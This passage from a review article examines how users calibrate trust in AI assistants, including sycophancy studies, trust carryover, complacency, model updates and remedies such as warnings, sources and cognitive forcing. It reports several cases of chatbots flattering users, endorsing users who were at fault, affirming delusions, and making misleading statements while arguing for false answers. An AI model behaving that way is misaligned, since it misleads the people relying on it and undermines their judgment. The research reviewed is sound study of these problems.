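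- Agreement also made participants less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws, which went with 0.25 points more trust.
- Compliments made the chatbot seem more like a social partner, which went with 0.16 points more trust.

Since these paths point in different directions, the results don't show that a chatbot that both praises and agrees necessarily loses trust overall. Participants also rated authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire, so anyone who generally liked the chatbot could have rated it highly on both. Trust may have influenced the authenticity ratings as much as perceived authenticity influenced trust.

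The compliments were also less noticeable than the researchers intended. Participants rated the complimentary chatbot 4.97 out of 7 for qualities such as warmth and friendliness, and the neutral one 4.81. This difference was statistically significant but tiny, so a reversal of the effect of agreement is surprising. The interaction was only modestly significant (p = .033) and needs to be replicated.

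If this finding holds up, users have some protection against the most obvious sycophancy but little against agreement in a plain, professional tone. Among participants who talked to the neutral, agreeing chatbot, 73% kept the same opinion or came to hold it more strongly, the highest share of any group, compared with 57% for the neutral, balanced one. However, participants' opinions didn't change significantly overall, and those who talked to a balanced chatbot shifted slightly further on average, so this is weak evidence that agreement entrenched anyone's views. The topic, self-driving cars, was also a matter of opinion, so the experiment can't show whether anyone trusted a chatbot more than its accuracy justified.

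### Sycophantic advice about personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of agreement on people who had arguably behaved badly. In two experiments, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum, all of which the community had blamed on the poster. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In a third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model over eight turns. The sycophantic model in this experiment endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

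The table shows how much higher or lower participants' ratings were after sycophantic replies than after critical ones, in points on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined conflict, tone also varied | Imagined conflict, stated source also varied | Own conflict, live chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
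| Trust in the advisor's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the advisor's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking the advisor again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

If the community's verdict was right, participants in the two imagined conflicts placed more trust in an advisor that had reached the wrong conclusion, and rated its ability higher. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views about them. Nobody had judged who was at fault in those real conflicts, so the sycophantic model may have been right to endorse some participants.

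Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

Because the experiments compared endorsement with criticism, they can't show whether endorsement raised trust or criticism lowered it. Cheng and colleagues had considered neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. Either way, users place less trust in an assistant that criticizes them than in one that endorses them, even when the criticism is justified.

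In the first experiment, half the replies had a warm, human-like tone and half had a neutral, machine-like one. Tone did not significantly affect how right participants felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. But sycophancy raised trust in the advisor's integrity by 0.57 points less when the reply was warm than when it was neutral. This result was barely significant, but it fits Sun and Wang's finding that agreement seems less sincere when it comes with compliments.

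In the second experiment, some participants were told that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person, although a model had written all the replies. Participants trusted the supposed AI less than the supposed person, by 0.56 points for ability and 1.09 for integrity, but sycophantic replies influenced their judgment of the conflict just as much whichever label they saw.

Participants who thought the advisor was more objective were more strongly affected by sycophancy. Many described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", mistaking their own views repeated back to them for an independent opinion. Most people allow for the possibility that a friend is taking their side out of loyalty, but users who think a machine has no loyalties see no reason to do the same with its agreement.

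Sycophantic chatbots can also increase people's belief that they are better than average. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports this finding from a series of experiments, two of them with about 1,000 participants each, in which people discussed political issues with sycophantic or disagreeable chatbots. This matters for reliance because people who feel surer of themselves are less likely to accept a correction, even from an assistant they trust.

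### Why agreeable assistants are common

People like agreement, and developers train models partly on what people like. Fortune (2026) reports that in a 2024 paper Anthropic described sycophancy as a general behavior of AI assistants, probably caused in part by human preference for sycophantic replies.

Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article on agreeable chatbots, describes an update of GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably more flattering, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company said that users' ratings can favor agreeable replies, and that adding them had weakened other training signals that kept sycophancy in check.

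Lee also describes an experiment by Hall and Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Each of its 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the participant's thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default settings.

Participants who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thoughts in more depth. Participants liked the default model about as much as the validating one, and engaged with the problem about as deeply.

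The default model's results are the most relevant for calibration, because most people never change the settings. They may not know that their assistant resembles one that researchers told to validate users. But the experiment measured how much people felt they had learned, not whether they understood the problem better or made better decisions. It also covered only one conversation on one kind of topic. People might come to value a challenging chatbot after its advice has worked out well.

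A short instruction from a developer can change how often a model agrees with users. Lee reports a test at the Georgia Institute of Technology in which eight models held 1,280 conversations with simulated users who had delusional beliefs. When the researchers told the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user, replies that affirmed a delusion fell by 73.8%. An assistant's agreement might therefore be a fairly good sign that the user is right, or nearly worthless, depending on instructions that users don't see.

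Many people ask AI for advice on decisions that give little useful feedback. In a South Korean survey that Lee cites, 44% of 1,019 recent users of generative AI had consulted it about mental health or personal problems. Of these, 18% said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey doesn't show how often the AI had merely agreed with what they already wanted to do. Someone who leaves a partner after an assistant endorses the idea may go on believing that the assistant reached the same conclusion independently.

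### Flattery in the first message

An assistant can also flatter people while disagreeing with them. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label 3,563 conversations from their four experiments for 14 features, including flattery, the use of mathematics and false statements. They then tested which features were associated with success when a model argued against the participant's answer.

Conversations containing flattery had 1.55 times the odds of persuasion when the researchers analyzed each feature separately, and 1.83 times when they analyzed the features together. When the model's first message contained flattery, the odds were 2.49 times as high. If a model persuaded 70% of people without early flattery, that increase would mean persuading about 85% with it.

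These figures don't show that flattery changed people's minds. A model may compliment users who are already coming round to its view, for example by calling their reasoning excellent once they accept its argument. Such associations can be misleading. For example, phrases that acknowledged the participant's view, such as "I get why you'd think that, but...", were associated with 61% lower odds of persuasion. Politeness is unlikely to have made people that much harder to persuade. Models probably used these phrases more when participants were resisting.

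Looking only at the model's first message reduces this problem, because the model hadn't yet seen how the participant responded to its argument. But the participant had already written an opening message, so Jones and colleagues adjusted for its length, whether it was a question or a statement, and whether it disagreed with the model or probed its position. Other differences could remain. Someone who begins with "I'm probably missing something, but here's my thinking" may invite a compliment and also be easy to persuade. Flattery and persuasion would then occur together even if flattery had no effect.

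To find out whether flattery itself persuades, researchers would have to randomly assign some participants to a model that flatters them and others to one that doesn't. The experiments with warm assistants came close, but those assistants combined praise with emojis and emotional language.

Flattery also varies by model. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered participants in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%. Yet GPT-5 persuaded most decision-makers at the first disagreement, so a model can be very persuasive with little flattery. Learning to distrust compliments would have done little to protect those participants. When GPT-5 argued for a false answer, it made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5.

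## Whether longer use improves calibration

Someone who uses an assistant for months has many more chances to learn how accurate it is than a participant in a one-hour experiment. Many people now have that much experience. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of people who talked to a chatbot over several sessions, cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults said they used AI every day.

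People who use an assistant for a long time can learn how accurate it is at one task, but they may also assume it is as accurate at other tasks and come to see checking as unnecessary. Suppose an office manager asks an assistant for spreadsheet formulas every day. She sees which formulas work, so her trust in them comes closer to matching their accuracy. She also starts to believe its answers about employment law, which is a mistake unless assistants that are good at formulas also tend to be good at law. After some months without trouble, she stops testing the formulas, so she learns little more about their accuracy, even if the assistant gets worse.

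### Carrying an impression to another task

In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, such an impression carried over to unrelated tasks, such as from grammar to travel planning. For every 10 points higher that participants rated the assistant at the end of one task, their expectations at the start of the next were 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the analysis.

Biswas and colleagues found that the assistant's true accuracy on the earlier task predicted what participants expected next, but it added nothing to the prediction once the researchers accounted for what participants believed about the assistant. They conclude that subjective impressions, rather than actual performance, shape expectations. But the same result would appear if everyone learned perfectly, because a good record can hardly influence people except by changing what they believe. The finding matters mainly when the impression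 is wrong, because a participant who overestimates the assistant after one task will still overestimate it at the start of the next, though by less.

The researchers treat any carryover between unrelated tasks as irrational, so in their view the 3 to 4 points should have been zero. That would be right if the tasks had nothing in common, but they share an assistant, and the user doesn't know how good it is. If it does better than she expected at grammar, it may be a better assistant than she thought.

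How much she should carry over depends on how closely accuracy on one task goes with accuracy on the other, across all the assistants she might be using. If we call this correlation ρ and assume that both tasks have the same average accuracy and the same spread, a simple linear model gives:

expected accuracy on the new task = starting expectation + ρ × (estimated accuracy on the old task − starting expectation)

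Suppose she expects 70% accuracy on any task before seeing results, and her estimate for grammar has risen to 90%. For travel planning, she should then expect 70% if ρ is 0 (a complete reset), 76% if ρ is 0.3, and 90% if ρ is 1. The slope of 0.3 to 0.4 that Biswas and colleagues measured is therefore reasonable for someone who thinks accuracy on one task is a weak guide to accuracy on another.

In the experiment, carryover pushed people's expectations the wrong way. The assistant's accuracy was fixed at 30%, 60% and 90% for the three tasks, so it averaged 45% in the task after the 90% one and 75% in the task after the 30% one. Participants had no way of knowing this. With real assistants, the right amount of carryover probably depends on how similar the two tasks are. It should be large from French translation to Spanish translation and small from grammar to travel planning. Users may misjudge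 which tasks are similar, since Dreyfuss and Raux found that people expect an AI to struggle with the problems that humans find hard.

### Judging unfamiliar answers by familiar ones

Carryover can be useful when users can check only some of an assistant's answers. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) tested this with 300 people. Half looked at pictures of animals and half at shapes. A simulated AI named each picture, and participants said whether they thought the name was correct. Some pictures were familiar, such as a cat or a triangle. Others showed obscure animals, such as a markhor (a wild goat), or shapes the researchers had invented, such as a "pyrangle". Familiar and unfamiliar pictures alternated, and participants got no feedback.

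Participants judged the AI correctly more than 99% of the time for familiar shapes and 90% for familiar animals. For unfamiliar pictures, they were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

Participants used the AI's performance on familiar pictures to decide whether to trust its answers on unfamiliar ones. The odds that they accepted its next answer on an unfamiliar picture were about 1.6 times as high when it had just named a familiar picture correctly as when it had just named one incorrectly. If they accepted half of its answers on unfamiliar pictures after a mistake, they would accept about 61% after a correct answer.

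The AI was 80% accurate in the first ten trials, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten. After the middle ten, average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 3.9 to 3.2 for shapes and from 4.4 to 3.7 for animals. Most of the AI's mistakes on familiar pictures came in those ten trials, so participants may have been reacting to the whole run of mistakes as well as to the latest one. Some said they went by the latest one. Misnaming one octopus is weak evidence that the AI will misname a markhor, but a run of such mistakes is a good reason to doubt all of its answers.

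The experiment suggests that people can get some of the benefit of feedback by checking an AI's answers against what they already know. This only helps when the AI's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar questions rises and falls together. When it doesn't, Pareek and colleagues point out, the same habit produces unwarranted trust or distrust. Naming a cat and naming a markhor are nearly the same task, so carrying trust from one to the other is much more reasonable than it would be for a lawyer who tests an assistant on contract law and then asks it about her blood pressure.

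### Trust over turns, days and weeks

People tend to trust a language model more as they keep using it, even within half an hour. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) gave 302 people up to 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay with help from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Before each new message to the model, participants rated how much they trusted it to support them and how confident they were that they could write the essay alone. On seven-point scales, trust rose by 0.11 points per exchange, and confidence fell by about the same amount.

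Most participants changed less than these averages suggest. For 77%, trust never moved more than one point from where it began. It ended at least two points higher for 16% and at least two points lower for 1%. Those whose trust rose had started at 4.0 on average, compared with 6.0 for the stable group. Part of this difference arises because someone who starts at 6 can't rise by two points on a scale that ends at 7.

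An essay has no correct answer, and the researchers didn't measure how accurate the model's help was, so we can't tell whether the extra trust was deserved. Even if it wasn't, the fall in confidence could increase reliance, since people delegate more questions to an AI when they feel less sure of themselves. Park and colleagues found that writers who lost confidence asked the model to edit their text directly more often than writers whose confidence was stable.

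*Tailored to you* reports a similar rise over a longer period. In every condition, participants found the chatbot more competent and useful from one session to the next, and also felt closer to it. This rise improves calibration only for users who began by expecting too little. Many people start with high expectations of language models, so it could make their calibration worse.

Programmers should calibrate their trust faster than essay writers, because they can run the code. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) followed 71 computer science students in California who were learning to use GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes and explains code. About half had never used it. The students filled in a trust questionnaire before and after an 80-minute class, and again after a ten-day project in which they used Copilot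 to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines.

Students' average trust in Copilot rose after the class and again after the project. But some students lost trust, and one of their main reasons was that Copilot had suggested incorrect code. Those whose trust rose mentioned that it had suggested correct code and used the surrounding program. After the project, students also stressed that Copilot needs a competent programmer to do some of the work by hand. The mix of rising and falling trust looks more like learning than a uniform rise would, because students who see different results should reach different conclusions. The class also included a lesson on how language models work and a demonstration by the instructor, so teaching may have contributed as much to the early rise as use did.

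Shah and colleagues measured trust without comparing it with Copilot's accuracy, so their results can't show which students were well calibrated. Running code also reveals only some of its faults. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet were more confident that it was secure. Students who watch code run for ten days may learn how often it runs without learning whether it is secure.

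Over several weeks, people's trust in an AI seems to reflect its accumulated record. In the visual search experiment in *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-based Recommendations*, 53 people rated their trust in an AI that gave them recommendations. The researchers predicted these ratings from the feedback participants had received. Their best model explained 65% of the variation in ratings it hadn't seen, and adding running totals of past outcomes raised this to 70%. The improvement suggests that old results still mattered, but it doesn't show that trust matched the AI's accuracy, because someone who always overreacts to mistakes is just as predictable as someone who responds correctly.

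Field evidence from workplaces is scarce. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals working with an AI planning system came to trust it over time, although they recognized that it was imperfect. Trusting the system is compatible with recognizing its flaws, since a user who knows which plans tend to go wrong can safely rely on the others.

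People's own accounts suggest that errors change how they use a chatbot more than whether they use it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) analyzed an online survey of 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, with mostly open questions about ChatGPT. Among users, 68% recalled encountering a hallucination, a plausible but false statement by a language model. Asked how such errors had affected their trust, 49% said not at all, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said a lot.

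People answered this survey only once, so it records what they remember about changes in their trust. At least two seem to have learned about hallucinations from an example in the survey itself, so they would have lost trust only minutes before reporting it. The 49% are also hard to interpret because some said they had been skeptical from the start, so one more error gave them no reason to change their minds.

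Many participants said their trust depended on the stakes. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put their trust at 70% to 80% when the information had to be correct. Ryser and colleagues count this as calibration, but the stakes don't change how likely an answer is to be right. It makes sense to expect the same accuracy in both cases and check only the answers that matter.

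### When users stop checking

Engineers have known for decades that people who supervise a reliable machine tend to watch it less closely than they should, a problem they call complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and found that complacency occurs when operators have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the machine for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also reviewed automation bias, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't report it, or follow the machine's advice when it is wrong. Training and instructions don't prevent this either.

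Parasuraman and Manzey explain both problems largely by attention, so someone's trust can be accurate while her reliance is not. The office manager may know that one formula in 20 is wrong and still let a wrong one through because she is answering the phone. More experience with the assistant would improve her estimate of its error rate, but a poor estimate didn't cause the mistake. The research concerned cockpits and control rooms, so it may apply better to someone who glances at an assistant's work while doing something else than to someone who reads a single answer carefully.

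Checking less can be reasonable rather than complacent. If testing a formula takes two minutes and fixing a wrong one takes an hour, testing saves time on average only when the chance of an error is above one in 30. A user with good evidence that the assistant is wrong once in 50 times is right to stop testing every formula.

But she also stops learning. Suppose an update raises the assistant's error rate from 2% to 20%, and she finds errors only by checking. The table shows how long she takes, on average, to find the first one.

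| Share of answers she checks | Answers until she finds an error | Wrong answers she has accepted by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 5 | 0 |
| Half | 10 | 1 |
| One in ten | 50 | 9 |
| One in 20 | 100 | 19 |

Even then, a single error wouldn't prove that anything had changed, because she expected one occasionally. Some wrong formulas would give absurd results that she would notice without a test, so the table describes errors that aren't obvious.

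Survey estimates of how often people verify AI output differ. In the study by Ryser and colleagues, 38% said they always verified what a chatbot told them, 51% said they sometimes did and 11% said they never did. They also cite a worldwide survey in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. The two surveys asked different people different questions. People may also overstate how careful they are, since some who said they verified everything also admitted to accepting summaries without question. Neither survey followed the same people over time, so we can't tell from them whether people check less after a year than at the start.

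Long use could also weaken a user's ability to notice errors. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* points out that studies of repeated use examine whether people rely on an AI appropriately, but not whether they can still do the work themselves. Losing that skill would also affect calibration, because users without feedback judge an assistant partly by comparing its answers with their own. On two-option questions, a user who is right 80% of the time agrees with one assistant 12 percentage points more often than with another that is 20 points less accurate. If the user's own accuracy falls to 70%, the gap shrinks to 8 points, and the user needs more than twice as many answers to tell the two assistants apart. Such a decline isn't inevitable. In a chess study by Riedl and Bogert that the same paper describes, players improved or stagnated depending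 on how they chose to use feedback from an AI.

### Frequent users and people who know more about AI

If longer use improved calibration, experienced users should be better than new ones at predicting when an assistant is right. Surveys usually compare how much the two groups trust the assistant, not how well they predict when it is right. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) surveyed 115 participants at universities, most of them computer science students. Frequent users trusted ChatGPT more than people who rarely used it, while participants who said they had a better understanding of how language models work trusted it less.

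The students may have learned from frequent use that ChatGPT is usually right, but it is just as likely that students who already trusted it chose to use it more. People who lose trust also tend to leave, which can make experienced users look more trusting even if nobody's trust increases. Suppose 50 new users expect an assistant to be right 90% of the time and another 50 expect 50%, so the average is 70%. If 10 of the first group and 30 of the second stop using it within a year, the average among those who remain is about 77%.

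Knowledge of AI has no consistent effect on trust. In this survey, people with a greater understanding trusted AI less. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, they started with higher expectations, but their knowledge made no reliable difference to how often they let the assistant answer. The two studies may have measured different things, since people were asked in one how well they understood language models and in the other filled in a broad questionnaire on AI skills. Shah and colleagues cite a survey in which programming students in an advanced course trusted AI assistants less than students in an earlier one. The advanced students may have been better at spotting bad code, or they may have asked for harder programs and received worse answers.

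None of these comparisons shows whether new or experienced users are better calibrated. To find out, researchers would have to ask both groups to predict an assistant's accuracy on the same questions, then compare each group's predictions with the results.

### When the model changes

All this assumes that the assistant stays the same long enough for users to learn about it. A user who rarely finds out whether an answer was right may need to ask about 900 questions. That takes three months at ten questions a day, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only two months after GPT-6 Astra.

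Someone who expects such changes should give recent answers more weight than old ones. Suppose an assistant has been right 90% of the time and an update cuts this to 60%. A user who has already seen 100 answers and counts every answer equally will still expect about 85% after 22 more. A user who always moves her estimate a tenth of the way toward the latest result will by then expect about 63%. But if the assistant's accuracy stays at 90%, her estimate will typically be off by about seven points, however long she uses it, because a few chance errors in a row always move it.

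The more similar a new version of an assistant is to the old one, the more reason users have to carry over what they learned. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon both seldom guess when they don't know an answer, so habits learned with one would work fairly well with the other. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol guessed far more often than GPT-6 Astra, so a user who had learned to check everything GPT-5.6 Sol said would have been too suspicious of its successor.

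People seem to assume that an update is an improvement. Pareek and colleagues tested this after the stretch in which their simulated AI was only 20% accurate. Some participants then read that the AI's model had received a technical update, while others read nothing. In the last ten trials, the AI was as accurate for both groups as at the start. Trust recovered only partly among those who had read nothing. Among those who had read about the update, it rose above its original level and ended about 0.7 points higher than in the other group on the seven-point scale. An apology from the AI also helped, while a denial of responsibility left trust lower than any other message did.

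An update is a good reason to disregard an assistant's bad record, so participants' trust could reasonably have returned to its starting level, but nothing they had seen justified trusting it more than that. The announcement would have been an equally good reason to disregard a good record. Real updates can also make an assistant worse in some respects. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra turned out to guess more often than GPT-6 Astra.

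## Attempts to make calibration faster

Researchers have tried to improve users' reliance on AI before people start using an assistant, while they read its answers, and when they decide whether to follow one. They usually consider a remedy successful if people accept fewer wrong answers. But people who become suspicious of every answer also accept fewer wrong ones, and they reject more correct ones too.

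### Discrimination and general caution

Suppose a user disagrees with an assistant on 100 two-option questions, and the assistant is right on 60 of them. One remedy makes her more cautious about every answer, while another helps her recognize which answers are wrong.

| | Right answers accepted (of 60) | Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | Her correct final answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No remedy | 48 | 28 | 60 |
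| General caution | 36 | 20 | 56 |
| Better discrimination | 48 | 20 | 68 |

General caution and better discrimination both reduce overreliance, the share of wrong answers she accepts, from 70% to 50%, but caution lowers her score by four and better discrimination raises it by eight. Without a remedy, she accepts 80% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, a gap of 10 percentage points. General caution leaves that gap at 10 points, while better discrimination widens it to 30.

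Caution helps when the assistant is wrong most of the time. If it had been right on only 40 of the 100 questions, the same drop in acceptance would have raised her score from 50 to 54. In many experiments half of the advice is wrong, so the results understate how much caution lowers scores with an assistant that is usually right.

### Warnings and training before use

Learning about an assistant's failures can lower a user's initial trust in it without showing her which answers to doubt. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian high-school students eight math puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong on four of them. Beforehand, roughly half the students spent about four minutes reading how ChatGPT works and where it fails, with screenshots of its mistakes. The others read only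 a short general introduction.

Students who had read about the failures accepted 49% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. They also accepted only 63% of the right ones, compared with 81%. The gap between their acceptance of right and wrong recommendations was 14 points, compared with 25 in the other group. The sample is too small to show that the text made students worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, but there is no sign that it helped. Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments with simulated AIs in which short texts did reduce overreliance, and in one case underreliance too.

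Telling people to be skeptical doesn't seem to work either. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had participants classify images with advice that got worse for part of the experiment. They told some participants to stay skeptical and review every piece of advice. According to a summary by TRR 318, the researchers' own center, this instruction didn't improve performance and tended to worsen it.

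Warnings did better in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which reports three experiments with an AI that made a systematic error. Participants who learned its error rate in the first experiment, or received a general warning in the second, made fewer mistakes and followed its biased advice less. In the third, a general warning didn't stop people from following wrong advice while they had the AI's help. A systematic error may be easier to spot once people know to look for one, so these results may not apply to a chatbot whose mistakes seem random.

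*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Students learned why language models make mistakes, then practiced judging replies and improving prompts. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half of these prompts left out important information, so they tended to produce poor answers.

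The 76 students who had attended the workshop accepted 52% of the incomplete prompts and 74% of the complete ones. For 40 students who hadn't, the figures were 67% and 79%. The gap was 23 points with training and 12 without, but the groups did not differ significantly on a standard measure of how well they told the two kinds of prompt apart (p = .15). There was better evidence that the workshop improved students' judgment of the chatbot's answers. The trained students also asked follow-up questions after 59% of the incomplete prompts they had accepted, compared with 28% in the other group. Their final scores were only slightly higher (11.4 against 10.3 out of 20). Timetables rather than chance determined which classes attended, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

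Training users can also improve the answers they get. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found that users' mistakes spread into a chatbot's advice and made the users' final work worse. Teaching users about AI and prompting made the chatbot copy their incorrect rankings less often, but some errors still spread.

Onboarding, a short introduction to a particular system, can be more specific than any of these lessons. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to find groups of similar cases in which people relied on an AI too much or too little. A language model then described each group, and the researchers taught users the rules that resulted. In tests on recognizing objects and answering questions, this could make people and the AI more accurate together.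 With a rule such as "don't trust it on photos taken at night", users have a reason to reject some answers and keep accepting others. But someone has to find the rules first, and they may stop being true when the model changes.

### Accuracy records

A user who is told an assistant's error rate learns at once what she might otherwise have to check dozens of answers to find out. Once Lu and Yin's participants knew a model's accuracy, for example, they mostly stopped judging it by how often it agreed with them. But she can't tell from a single figure which answers to accept. Like Ben in the example at the start, she would need separate figures for different subjects.

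Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that the many test scores developers publish mean much to most users. Their example is an accuracy of 85% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. They propose plain summaries of how a model is likely to perform, but haven't tested them. Feedback on individual answers is more informative than any summary, and people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues learned from it to rely less on a bad chatbot.

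### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An assistant can also show evidence next to each answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans eight two-option questions, along with answers from an invented assistant called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants received no feedback.

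| What came with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Gap | Correct final answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −11 points | 45% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 points | 48% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | +5 points | 53% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | +3 points | 52% |

When Theta gave no evidence for its answers, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers sounded more plausible. Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Sources alone helped people tell the two apart, increasing reliance on right answers and reducing it on wrong ones.

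The improvement still left participants close to guessing, partly because 189 of the 308 never clicked a link to a source. When there was no explanation, participants opened sources about equally often for right and wrong answers (28% in both cases). Users in an earlier experiment also didn't focus their checking on the answers that needed it. Even when participants opened a source for one of Theta's wrong answers, they reached the correct answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they didn't open one.

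When answers came without an explanation, people took about 11 seconds longer with sources if the answer was right and 30 seconds longer if it was wrong. Unlike most remedies, sources made people rate the replies more highly. But they also raised people's confidence in their final answers even when Theta was wrong, from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. People who don't open a link may take it as proof. The sources here were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that irrelevant or invented ones could make the problem worse.

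Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, it replied yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted the answer and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Only three explanations contained contradictions, and all three accompanied wrong answers, so the study can't show whether a contradiction would also make people reject a right answer.

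Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions for users. This would probably help them tell right answers from wrong ones only if contradictions were more common in wrong answers. Similarly, matching wording to a model's confidence works only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right.

### Making people think first

People may also fail to use the evidence in front of them. Designers can try to prevent this with cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick decision so that people think about it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 participants. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

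The task was to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a photograph of a meal and replace it with something similar in flavor. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of cases. When it was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those in the three cognitive forcing designs. Cognitive forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient in these cases from 8% to 27%. People without any AI did better, at 49%.

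Over all the meals, however, forcing made almost no difference: people got 57% right with it and 56% without it. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, these figures imply that forcing lowered people's accuracy on those meals from about 72% to 67%, though this is a rough calculation from statistically adjusted averages. People became better at rejecting bad advice, but they also rejected a few more good suggestions, which canceled out most of the benefit.

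Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the simpler ones. People who trusted the system more, or wanted to use it more often, tended to do worse when it was wrong. The strictest measure required choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement. On that measure, when the AI was wrong, forcing helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need it least.

Making people answer first doesn't always help, and it increased overreliance in the student-support experiment by Spillner and colleagues. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgments of whether psychiatric patients might become violent. *AI Watchdog* also cites five experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. The effort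 of checking may explain why people ignore evidence that would help them. People can notice a contradiction between two numbers in seconds, but checking a legal argument can take longer than asking a lawyer.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people engage with advice from GPT-4o. Their 400 participants first answered difficult reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test by themselves. One group then read ordinary advice. A second read the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third read it with the model's most uncertain words highlighted in red. A fourth read advice that argued for an answer without stating it. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

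| Type of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Without a stated answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting mostly made people more cautious in general. The reminder did best, which is surprising because it was the same for every answer. Perhaps it led people to reread the argument. But the result was only just statistically significant (p = .04), and Bo and colleagues tested several remedies on two tasks, so it could be due to chance. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a warning icon had no effect.

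The second task was to estimate how many beans were in a jar, and the reminder made little difference. If moving more than halfway toward the advice counts as following it, people given ordinary advice followed 80% of the good advice and 61% of the bad, a gap of 19 points. With the reminder, the gap was 21 points. It disappeared when people had to work out the recommended number themselves, as they followed 45% of both the good and the bad advice. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate.

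Bo and colleagues measured success by dividing the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. This ratio can rise just because people become more cautious about all advice. In the example at the start of this section, such caution raises the ratio from 1.14 to 1.20 but leaves the gap between the two rates unchanged. All three remedies led people to rate the advice as less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate.

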